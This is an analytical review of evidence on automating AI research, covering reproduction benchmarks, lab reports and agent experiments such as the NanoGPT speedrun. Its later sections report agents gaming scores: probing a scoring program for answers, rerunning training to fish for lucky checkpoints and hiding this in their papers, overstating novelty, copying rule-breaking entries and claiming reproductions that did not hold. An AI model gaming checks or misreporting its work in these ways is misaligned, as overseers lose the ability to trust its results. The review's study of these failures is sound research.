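Such predictors can be small. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, fine-tuned a small open model on results from public leaderboards in language processing. It reached 77.1% under the same strict rule, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training. On 705 pairs from other areas, such as speech synthesis and the properties of molecules, the small model fell to 45.7% and GPT-5 to 46.0%. The change of subject may explain only part of the fall, because this test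 included close contests and the main test did not. Even so, a laboratory in a new area could not count on the model reaching 77.1%.

These systems predict which method will do better on a benchmark someone has already chosen, not whether the benchmark tests the claim. If the persona agent had used one to predict which technique would produce a higher count of cheerful words, a correct prediction would not have helped, because that count was a poor measure of cheerfulness.

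A predictor that could explain its answers would be more useful for designing experiments, since its reasons might point to a missing control or a better comparison. Mule and colleagues trained several versions to give reasons, and the best of these were only a few points less accurate. But one version began giving superficial reasons, such as that an idea was more recent, even when the descriptions included no dates. The researchers have not yet measured how much their predictor would help in a real project. For now, such systems are better suited to choosing which experiments to run first than to designing them.

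### Whether design belongs with ideas

The shadow evaluations are the best evidence for treating idea generation and experiment design as separate stages. The case for automating ideas first groups them together because both produce text. But the same experts judged both stages of the same projects, and they thought the agents proposed sensible directions and then tested them badly. This comparison does not depend on scores from different scales, although it covers only two projects.

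Designing a good test seems harder for AI than suggesting an approach to a given question, but it may not be harder than choosing the question. Human researchers supplied the questions in the shadow evaluations, so the agents did not have to find a problem worth studying. AutoHRS did ask agents to find one, and scored their plans slightly higher than their best ideas.

The answer also depends on when the design takes place. Idea2Plan and the study by Goel and colleagues test the plan that a researcher writes before any results exist. Models are quickly getting better at writing these plans, and a person can check a plan before anyone spends money on the experiment. A laboratory could reasonably automate this planning together with idea generation.

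The agents in the shadow evaluations mostly failed later, when an experiment gave a disappointing result and they had to decide whether the idea was wrong or the test was too weak. That decision requires results, so unlike a first plan, it cannot be automated before implementation. It also requires research judgement, which the agents lacked. Their AI reviewers recognised that the traits were hand-picked and the word lists were a doubtful measure, but only after the agent had run its experiments and written a draft. A review of the plan could have raised both problems on the first day, but the agent would still have needed to design a better experiment instead of adding another caveat.

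## Has implementation become more reliable than idea generation?

In the shadow evaluations, agents did almost all of the engineering without help, but experts still rejected their papers. People who hold the opposite view would expect this, because they think that in research done on computers, AI will take over building and running experiments first and deciding what to investigate last.

### The case for automating implementation first

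Their main reason is that an agent can use crashes and failed tests to repair its own code within minutes. Developers can also use these tests to train a model on thousands of programming tasks, rewarding the attempts that pass. Nobody can write such a test for a research question. It may take months to learn whether a question was worth asking, and researchers never find out where the questions they rejected would have led.

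In the debate over *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project released in April 2025, one participant predicted that models would probably learn to choose better experiments well after they learned to implement them. Another replied that a model could learn to choose well by seeing a very large number of experiments, by learning more from each one than people do, or by reasoning long enough to make up for weak judgement. If seeing many experiments is the only method that works, implementation has to come first, because something has to run them all. But the second participant also suggested a shortcut: training models on existing research logs or on interviews with researchers.

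In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that the company's model, Claude, can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but still falls far short of them in choosing goals. They compare AI's progress to a career in which a new employee carries out tasks that someone else has specified, a more experienced one receives a goal and works out the method, and the most senior people decide which problems to work on.

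OpenAI's targets follow the same order. Fortune (2026) describes the first as an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, due in September 2026. The second, due by March 2028, is an automated researcher that could set its own research questions. These targets show what OpenAI expects, which may turn out to be wrong.

### Reproducing published results

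Reproducing a paper is a good test of implementation because the paper supplies the idea, the design and a known result to aim for. The clearest progress has come on CORE-Bench, one of the benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues cited in May 2025 as evidence of an implementation gap. On this benchmark, an AI agent receives a paper's code and data and answers questions about the results. At the hardest level, it must also install the supporting software and run the code.

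The best agents scored about 20% at this level in 2024. In December 2025 the benchmark's developers announced, in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, that Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 95%. The previous best had been 51%, which the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists for Claude Opus 4.1. By June 2026, according to *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), the top agent scored 100% on a corrected version and the next four tied at 97.4%. (The 55.6% that Zhu and colleagues listed for GPT-4o presumably comes from an easier level.)

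Much of the jump in 2025 came from a better scaffold, the software around the model. Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the scaffold built by the benchmark's developers and 78% in Claude Code. The rest came from grading, since the developers found eight correct answers that their program had marked wrong and dropped one task whose data was no longer online. Weak scaffolds and scoring errors may therefore explain some of the implementation gap of early 2025. The model mattered too, since Opus 4.1, released three months earlier, scored 42% in Claude Code, less than its 51% in the developers' scaffold.

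CORE-Bench is also easier than most real reproduction. Its developers left out code that took more than 45 minutes to run, and they ask for only some of each paper's results. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) adds that the benchmark's papers come from a service that favours projects already known to reproduce.

PaperBench is harder, because agents must replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch without the original code. In its cheaper variant, Code-Dev, a grader assesses the code without running it or checking any results (*What Makes AI Research Replicable?*, 2025). A Code-Dev score therefore isn't comparable to the 26% that o1 scored on the full benchmark.

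In *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), the difficulty of reproducing a result depends on what the human researchers released. The benchmark covers 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, Salunkhe and colleagues picked the experiment that supports the main claim with the least computing. They fixed in advance the number to reproduce, how close the agent had to get and how much computing it could use. For one paper on adapting a vision model, the agent had to reach an accuracy close to 79.42% on a standard image dataset. An AI auditor then traced each reported number to the run that produced it, and gave zero to any agent that had copied the number from the paper.

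| What the researchers released | What the agent had to do | Papers reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | Run the experiment | 41% |
| Code and data | Train the model, then run the experiment | 27% |
| Data only | Write the code from the paper's description | 15% |

People cannot reproduce every paper either. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an earlier effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers, or 64%, without using the original code. Those were different papers, so the comparison with 15% is rough, but the gap is large.

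This study left Claude, GPT and Gemini out of the four models it tested because they would have cost too much to run, so its success rates probably understate what the best agents can do. Some evidence on stronger models comes from the nonprofit SecureBio, which had GPT-6 Astra rebuild six biological AI models from published papers when OpenAI was preparing to release it in September 2026. The rebuilt models reached 83% of the published performance on average, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier. But a rebuilt model at 83% could still fail RECLAIM, which requires a close match.

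On Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science*, a set of 70 tasks from scientists' own work, GPT-6 Astra completed 68.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 63.3%. Claude Fable 5.1, another recent model, completed only 40%. The tasks include analysing data, running simulations and fitting models, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). The review also cites a 2026 test in which no agent reproduced a physics paper from start to finish, but notes that most such results come from older models.

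### What OpenAI reports

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* on 6 September 2026 that it had met its target for an automated research intern. The intern is meant to handle well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

Most of the published figures measure how much the agents work. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. Among everyone in the organisation, including project managers, the median person used more than $600 of AI output a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. These figures show that people find agents worth using for research, but a night an agent spends on a failed repair adds as much to them as a night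 spent on a successful one.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge task outcomes and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. However, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, so much of this automation was still supervised.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, from deciding what to do to communicating findings. High-level planning made up a minimal share, while research code, technical help and monitoring of training runs had all grown. This fits the implementation-first view but is weak evidence that the agents plan badly. Deciding to drop a project can take one sentence, while its code can take thousands of lines, so planning would account for little of the output even if agents did all of it.

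Tests of the models are better evidence of their ability. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. The model solved 78% of them, which was still below OpenAI's threshold for rating a model's self-improvement capability as high.

In another case, GPT-5.6 Sol handled the post-training of a smaller model, Luna, from a short and rather vague prompt. Post-training teaches a model particular skills after it has learned from large amounts of text. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* later added a correction from Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, who said that most of the settings already existed from Sol's own post-training and that Sol adapted them and ran the training. Liu estimated that this would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps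 two extra weeks. Sol therefore did a substantial amount of implementation, but people had already done most of the design.

Sol did less well when it had to devise the training itself. In one test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), an agent has five hours to improve a small model and must choose the data, the method and the experiments. Sol was better than its predecessor at preparing data and running experiments, but OpenAI found that its new models "often collapse to a narrow set of strategies". This comparison supports the implementation-first view more directly than the usage figures, because it concerns the same models on the same task.

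### What Anthropic reports

Anthropic's essay also reports that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company added to its main codebase. The essay's best evidence on implementation is a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The multiples depend on how inefficient the starting code was, but the comparisons between models and with people are fair.

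Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks that employees gave it rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. In these tasks, the employee had not specified the problem clearly. Another Claude model judged success, and the tasks changed over time. In the essay's example, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude tested one setting after another until it found the cause. Claude had to choose its own method, but it was easy to check whether the jobs had stopped crashing.

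Anthropic tested judgement more directly, using 129 moments in real work sessions when its researchers had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude the work up to each moment and asked for the next step. A second Claude model, which was shown how the session ended, rated whether Claude or the researcher had made the better choice. It rated Claude's choice better 51% of the time when testing the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time when testing Mythos Preview in April 2026.

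The 64% does not show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because the test included only moments when the researcher had made a mistake. In a footnote, Anthropic reports that in the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Nobody carried out Claude's suggestions, so the judge was comparing a plan with a choice whose consequences it already knew. The execution study by Si, Hashimoto and Yang showed that an idea can become much less appealing once someone tries it. The rise from 51% to 64% suggests that Claude's judgement is improving, but the 64% itself is weak evidence of how good that judgement is.

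In their essay, Favaro and Clark ask what would follow if people mainly set the direction, which they describe as a "single-digit fraction of work", and Claude did the rest. The figure is a share of all work, and the essay gives no measurement to support it. The Decoder made the conclusion sound stronger by reporting that people at Anthropic are responsible for only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. In the scenario Favaro and Clark describe, people still make most of those decisions.

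One result from Anthropic doesn't fit a simple order in which implementation becomes reliable before idea generation. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment themselves. However, their result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

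People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. With a score to aim for, the agents could generate ideas, design experiments and implement them. This suggests that the important distinction is whether a task can be verified, and that implementation is ahead mainly because more of it can be verified.

### Four attempts at a whole project

Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra, the researchers behind *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, describe in detail how their four attempts went. Six AI agents, all running Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled steps such as proposing ideas, planning experiments and checking the results, while Claude Code wrote and ran the code. Each idea combined two existing papers, and Trehan and Chopra asked the researchers behind those papers for their opinion before going ahead. One project finished:

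| Idea | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Teach AI players to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in the card game Hanabi | The agent wrote a simplified skeleton of the method and kept returning to an outdated software library | Failed while running the experiment |
| Plan actions by searching through possible futures in an unpredictable world | Training was too slow, so the agent replaced the search with a simpler standard method | Failed at evaluation |
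| Train a model to predict what a vision system would perceive in a scene, instead of every pixel | The agent fed in zeros in place of rewards, and one line of code cut off the new training signal | Failed at evaluation |
| Detect jailbreaks by how much a model's answers vary in meaning | The method missed 85–98% of jailbreaks, so the agents turned the project into a study of why | Accepted at Agents4Science |

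Trehan and Chopra call the main problem implementation drift. When an agent ran into difficulty, it tended to switch to something simpler and more familiar instead of finding the cause. In the planning project, the program completed less than 1% of its training steps in an hour. The agent treated the slowness as an error, rewrote the program without the search the project was meant to test, and described the result as "vastly more efficient". The computing service's time limits contributed to this change, so a better set-up might have prevented it.

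Even with the search restored, the experiment couldn't have shown a difference between the new method and the standard one, because the agents had chosen a simple grid game in which both methods avoided almost every disaster. They had also planned only one run.

The single success is weak evidence of how often such projects would work. After the earlier failures, Trehan and Chopra picked the jailbreak idea because it needed data analysis rather than a complicated new model, so it looked easy to carry out. People also had to point out meaningless outputs that the agents had overlooked and tone down the paper's claims. All the models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably avoid some of these mistakes, such as relying on outdated libraries.

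### Code that runs and code that tests the idea

In the project about predicting a vision system's perception, a line of code cut off the training signal without crashing the program, so the model kept training without the one change that the experiment was supposed to test. Checking only for crashes or for a result in the right format would not have caught the error.

The same thing could easily happen in the training-schedule project. Suppose an agent writes the new schedule correctly, but the training program never uses it, so the step size stays constant. All thirty runs finish, and the script computes their error rates accurately. The agent might then report that the new schedule makes no difference or does harm, although it never tested the schedule. To catch this, someone would have to record the step size during training and compare it with the plan.

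Mistakes like these were more common in RECLAIM than failures to get a result. Salunkhe and colleagues had a language model label the main outcome of each of the 400 runs. In 68 runs, the agent could not install the software, never started an experiment or failed before producing a number. In 147, it ran the wrong experiment, measured the wrong file or model, or rebuilt the method without checking any of it against the paper's figures. The stronger agents were more likely to check their code but no less likely to measure the wrong thing.

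The agents were also poor judges of their own success. One claimed it had reproduced 43 papers when the auditor confirmed 10, while the best agent claimed 19 and the auditor confirmed 27. The agents rarely ran out of resources, since failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average. When successful agents had to rebuild a method, they checked the rebuilt part against a number in the paper before starting compute-intensive runs.

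That check is only partly available in new research. An agent can confirm that its version of the usual training schedule gives the error rate that earlier papers report, but no paper contains the right answer for the new schedule. Scores on reproduction benchmarks therefore probably overstate how reliably agents can implement a new idea. Fei and colleagues found that in 72% of runs, the code did not do what the report described. The agents they tested had no published number to match, and they included some strong models from 2026.

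Even so, a person or another agent can find most implementation errors by reading the code and the logs. In the planning project, the agent that evaluated the results noticed that the program no longer contained the search and objected that the program's name was misleading. Mistaken ideas are much harder to catch by reading them. In the study by Wen and colleagues, five experts voted on which method in each pair was better, and they did no better than chance.

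Implementation is now more reliable than idea generation in computational research, if we take the effort of checking into account. The lead is large when a program can score the result, and smaller when the method is new. It also applies to supervised work. Salunkhe and colleagues spent $66 per confirmed reproduction, including the cost of failed runs, which is cheap enough to tolerate many failures. But they could tell which runs had succeeded only because they had fixed the right answer beforehand and had an auditor check every run.

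## Can idea generation be automated without automating the experiments?

A language model can write research proposals without anyone running an experiment, but nobody will know which proposals were good until someone tests them. Without those results as feedback, the model may stop getting better at generating ideas.

People could test the ideas, but this would be expensive. Each project in the execution study by Si, Hashimoto and Yang cost roughly $3,200. At that rate, testing the 800 ideas tried in one of the searches described below would have cost more than $2.5 million. A model that predicts results from published papers is a cheaper source of feedback, but such models become much less accurate outside the area they were trained on. Several groups have instead automated the experiments along with the ideas.

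### Turning a written idea into a result

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a program that takes written ideas and returns measured results. Chenglei Si had also led the 2024 comparison and the execution study, in which AI ideas lost their lead once people carried them out. The team wanted to know whether results from real experiments could improve a model's ideas.

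The program has three parts: an implementer, a scheduler and a worker. The implementer prompts a language model for ten versions of the code changes that an idea needs. If a version does not fit the existing code, the implementer sends the model the error message, and the model can revise that version up to twice. The implementer keeps the first version that fits. The scheduler then works out what hardware the experiment needs and requests it, and the worker runs the experiment and records the result. If the code crashes, the idea gets no result. The implementer checks that the changes fit the existing code, but not that they carry out the idea, so a score may sometimes be for a different method from the one proposed.

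Si and colleagues tried the program on two problems. The first was pre-training, in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. They took this problem from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a set loss as fast as possible. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. During the search, each idea got 25 minutes of training and a score of 1 divided by the final loss.

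The second problem was post-training a model to solve mathematics questions. The starting point was GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that rewards a model's better attempts. The score was the model's accuracy on a separate set of questions. In early trials of the pre-training task, some ideas let the model see the text it was supposed to predict, so the team locked the scoring code for both tasks.

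Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could get about nine in ten of their own pre-training ideas to run. The success rate depended heavily on which model wrote the code. When Sonnet implemented its own post-training ideas, 84% ran, compared with only 42% when GPT-5 implemented them. An idea can therefore fail to produce a result because of the model that implemented it, rather than because of a flaw in the idea.

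### What the feedback added

The first way of using the results was evolutionary search. In each round, the model wrote 50 or 80 ideas and the program tested them all. The next round's prompt included earlier results. The model had to write some of the new ideas by combining the strengths of ideas that had beaten the starting method, and make the rest completely different from what it had already tried. At first, half of the new ideas were combinations, and that share grew over time.

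| Task | Starting method | Best result from the search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training (accuracy) | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Pre-training (time to reach the target loss) | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human score of 68.8% came from the best student in a Stanford course that set the same task as an assignment. The search's lead of 0.6 points means little, because its score is the best of hundreds of attempts on the same questions. The human time of 2.1 minutes came from speedrun contestants who had been improving on one another's methods for more than a year.

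The clearest evidence that feedback helped is a comparison with GPT-5 on the pre-training task. Si and colleagues had the model write 240 ideas without seeing any results, and compared the best with the best from three rounds of 80 ideas with feedback. The two methods did about equally well in the first round, but the search with feedback did much better as soon as it had results to build on.

The experiments were also essential for finding the few good ideas among many bad ones. Ideas that needed new code, rather than different settings, had an average loss between 3.42 and 3.89, depending on the model. The starting method's loss was 3.255, so these ideas raised the loss on average, although a few very bad ideas may account for much of the increase. The best of them reached a loss between 3.14 and 3.21.

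Given feedback, Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas over ten rounds, while Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 soon levelled off. Sonnet produced its best post-training method in the second round after the first batch. Part of the gain came from Sonnet's finding that a simpler version of the algorithm worked better on this task, and most of the rest came from tuning the settings. Si and colleagues did not test whether the best ideas work on larger models or other data.

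### Why reinforcement learning settled on safe ideas

Evolutionary search changes only the model's prompt, not the model. Si and colleagues also tried to use reinforcement learning to train a model to have better ideas. For the pre-training task, an open model, Qwen3-30B, wrote 128 ideas per round, and the program tested them in parallel on 1,024 graphics processors. The reward was again 1 divided by the loss, and an idea that failed to run earned zero.

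Over 68 rounds, the average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246, but the best idea in each round did not improve. The model had narrowed its proposals mostly to two easy changes, which made up 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round and 119 of the 128 in the last. One replaced a standard way of rescaling a network's internal signals with another, and the other averaged the network's weights over training.

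The arithmetic of the reward shows why. The average reward for a type of idea is

chance that the code runs × 1 / loss

Suppose an easy change runs 95% of the time and leaves the loss at its starting value. Its average reward is 0.95 × 1/3.255, or about 0.29. A bold idea would cut the loss to 3.0, better than anything the search found, but its code runs only half the time. Its average reward is 0.5 × 1/3.0, or about 0.17, so training on this reward will favour the easy change.

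Fewer crashes could explain the whole increase. If the share of ideas that ran had grown from 63% to 80%, and every idea that ran had only matched the starting method, the average reward would still have risen from 0.194 to 0.246. Si and colleagues found that ideas with longer reasoning behind them more often failed to run, and the model's reasoning became shorter during training. They briefly tried three remedies, including a penalty for proposing similar ideas, but saw no clear benefit.

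A laboratory usually wants one excellent idea more than a hundred acceptable ones, so a reward that raises average quality doesn't suit its needs. Better implementation would also help, because crashes would lower the scores of fewer bold ideas. In this experiment, at least, implementation quality limited what the idea generator could learn.

### Agents that test as they go

The Anthropic agents mentioned earlier, which far outperformed two human researchers on an open safety problem, worked more freely. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave them a problem that stands in for a future one: how people could supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. A small, weak model labels some examples, with mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The agents had to find a training method that would make the strong model as good as if all its labels had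 been correct. The score is

(accuracy with the method − weak model's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy)

If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 75% scores 0.75. In the main task, the models judged which of two chatbot answers was better.

Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for five days and shared their findings on a forum. Their best method scored 0.97, at a cost of about $22 per agent-hour. The two people reached 0.23, but the conditions favoured the agents. The people were tuning four existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers to the scoring program as often as they liked, which let them practise on the final test.

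During development, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance and gave these to the agents. The agents progressed much more slowly than when they started with only a vague direction and formed their ideas while experimenting. The prepared ideas clustered around a few approaches, and many that had sounded sensible failed in practice. These trials were informal, but they suggest that automating idea generation separately from the experiments makes the ideas worse.

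Agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, from proposing an idea to analysing the results. Without one, they often ran a quick, small test of an idea's main assumption before running the full experiment. In the training-schedule project, an agent might first train one classifier for a few minutes to see whether large steps stop it from settling too early. If they don't, the agent can drop the idea and avoid thirty runs.

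The agents could also read the records of a failed run, whereas the evolutionary search by Si and colleagues relied mostly on a score. A score doesn't explain why an idea failed, but the records may show that one setting was too high, in which case the idea deserves another try.

The agents still needed some human help with ideas. When Wen and colleagues assigned each agent a different broad direction, the group made faster progress and reached a higher final score. Without assigned directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as having a model learn from its own predictions.

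### Gaming the score and transferring the method

Some of the agents' gains came from tricks. The agents trained models from many random starting points, kept the one that happened to perform best and used it to train the next generation. They also extracted correct answers from the scoring program by changing one prediction and checking whether the score went up or down. On a mathematics task, they found that the most common answer to a question was often the right one. On a coding task, they ran the code to see whether it worked, so they needed neither the weak nor the strong model.

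Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as strict as around ten over hundreds of hours of work. The team therefore recommends using entirely new data to test any method that agents discover.

They did this with two of the methods. The best one also worked on the mathematics and coding tasks, and the other worked on mathematics but not on coding. The team then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-size model, using Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of getting the large model's own judgements was too crude, so the method might still work. For now, the 0.97 is evidence that agents can solve the small version of the problem.

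### Improving on published papers

*ScientistTwo* applies a similar loop to many more problems. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google Cloud, gave their system 107 research problems from papers at leading machine-learning conferences. The system beat the published result on 86 of them, with an average relative improvement of 25.2%.

For each problem, the system lists the weaknesses of the published method, proposes ways to fix them and ranks these ideas by how novel they seem. The ranking mainly determines which ideas the system tests first, so it matters less here that reviewers' novelty ratings predicted success poorly in the execution study. The system then reproduces the published method on part of the benchmark and compares each idea with it on the same part. Based on this small test, an AI critic discards the idea, sends it back for adjustment or approves it for a test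 on the full benchmark.

Later rounds build on both successes and failures, and add untried ideas from the original list so the search does not get stuck. The system then removes the parts of the winning method one at a time to see which matter. Finally, it writes a paper and runs more experiments in response to an AI reviewer's criticism.

Luck alone is unlikely to explain improvements on 86 problems, but it could explain some of them, because the system keeps testing ideas until enough of them beat the published result or it reaches a limit. If each of 20 useless ideas had a 5% chance of looking better by accident, at least one would do so 64% of the time.

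The average of 25.2% is also hard to interpret, because a relative improvement depends on how the result is expressed. Cutting an error rate from 2% to 1% is a 50% improvement, but the same change expressed as accuracy, from 98% to 99%, is an improvement of about 1%.

AI reviewers gave the system's papers higher scores than the average accepted paper. But the study by Zhang and colleagues showed that such reviewers can overrate a manuscript, so the measured gains are better evidence than the review scores. Even if every gain is real, the system began with a great deal of human work. The researchers behind the original papers had already found the problem, chosen the datasets and measures, and produced a method with weaknesses to fix.

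### Matching a human invention

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a stricter test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch tested whether an agent could invent a method as good as a recent human one it had never seen, rather than just find any improvement. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a form of post-training in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each agent had a strong existing method to start from, 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

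GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. Its method made training much slower, though, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of time. Even this gain seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Their reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its paper mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's paper left them out. Both papers also presented their methods as newer and more useful than they were. A laboratory would have to check every result, which removes much of the benefit of delegating the work.

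Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, without mentioning where the method came from. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several poor results. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and the model still could not match the original result. Having the right idea was therefore not enough, and the agents failed partly at implementation.

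This test covers only one invention, and it is demanding because SDPO is a published success, while other researchers who tried to improve on the same methods presumably failed. A typical human team with the same budget might also have achieved much less than SDPO. But Epoch's agents had an automatic score, as did the agents in the more successful projects, so a score alone does not make a model inventive.

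### The NanoGPT speedrun

The speedrun shows, over a longer period, what agents can do when they have a score to improve. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) reports that leading models of the time, such as R1 and o3-mini, struggled to reproduce human contestants' past records even with a detailed explanation of the code changes. A year later, agents were setting records themselves.

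In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), the AI company Prime Intellect described two weeks of work by two agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5. They competed in a version of the contest that allows changes only to the training procedure, mainly the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the model's weights), and counts training steps instead of minutes. After about 10,000 runs, Claude had reached the target in 2,930 steps and Codex in 2,950, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline.

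How much credit the agents deserve is debatable, because they could read the improvements that human contestants had posted publicly. Claude's record-setting method relied on several of these improvements, including an optimizer called Contra-Muon. People had overtaken the agents shortly before the last session. The team restarted the agents with the latest human records, as Prime Intellect researcher Bakouch (2026) explained in a talk, *the era of (auto) research*. In another session, the rules required every idea to be new, and neither agent could improve on the baseline.

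People also routinely borrow ideas in this contest. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sorted the records by whether the idea was imported from elsewhere, adapted or invented for the speedrun. One human record used an existing software library. Others were based on new methods, such as Muon, an optimizer that developers now use well beyond the contest. The agents' records are therefore legitimate, but they are evidence of skill at combining and tuning methods, not of invention.

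Copying can also spread mistakes. OpenAI ran a similar contest in which most participants used coding agents. *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that many entries were small changes to the leading ones. When an entry broke the rules and got an unusually good score, other agents sometimes copied it and kept developing the same invalid approach.

### The speedrun without the internet

Prime Intellect removed the opportunity to copy in a second experiment, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026. It ran 18 models a total of 153 times with no internet access. They started from a basic method that needed 3,290 steps, when the human record was 2,600. These are some of the best results:

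| Model | Fewest steps | Share of the gap to the human record closed | Days of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 |

The runs lasted different lengths of time because Prime Intellect continued only the most promising ones after the first day. At 24 hours, Fable 5 had closed about 41% of the gap and was 35 steps ahead of Opus 5, which is less than the typical difference between two runs of the same model. GPT-5.5 did far worse than in May, when it had human records to read but also much more time.

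None of the agents found a fundamentally new method. The successful changes all resembled published ones. Some were schedules that keep the training steps large for longer, similar to the researcher's idea in the training-schedule project. The agents had no internet access, but they had learned from the research literature during training.

Most of the models found similar ideas but differed in how well they ran experiments. Weaker models gave up on ideas after one disappointing run or after failures caused by their own bugs. Grok 4.5 twice rejected a useful technique because its own implementation was wrong. Stronger models repeated borderline tests and retried failed ideas after other parts of the method had changed. Fable 5 found pairs of changes that made training worse individually but better together. An idea generator that couldn't run experiments could hardly have found these pairs.

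In a July note, METR (2026) asked what agents' improvements are worth. It measured this by the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would make equal progress. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. From interviews with two contestants, METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, to speed up training by 1%.

METR then ran six agents on the version of the speedrun that counts training time, starting from the record of March 2026. The agents' horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, which corresponds to a speed-up of at most 1.2%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR retested their final methods. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The agents' many experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so a more economical set-up could make the runs cheaper, though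 METR doubts it would improve their best results much.

One experiment produced a speed-up of about 1% while the other closed 82% of a gap, partly because METR did not test Fable 5, the strongest model in the August experiment. Prime Intellect's agents also started with a basic method that many known techniques could improve, while METR's started with one that contestants had already refined through 78 records. Prime Intellect also cites a test by another company, Intology, in which agents working offline for about 2.7 days recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress.

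The same distinction helps explain why Fable 5 did so well in the speedrun and so badly in Epoch's test. In the speedrun, it could combine many small improvements of familiar kinds, but matching SDPO probably required one large idea that was new to it. A shortage of computing can't be the main reason for its poor result in Epoch's test, because its best speedrun used eight graphics processors for 8.7 days, or at most about 1,700 processor-hours, little more than half of what Epoch allowed.

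Results like these may quickly become outdated. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) add that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

### Choosing the score

In all the successful projects, people had chosen an automatic score in advance, and the agents could test many ideas against it. This allowed AI to take over idea generation, implementation and much of the experiment design together.

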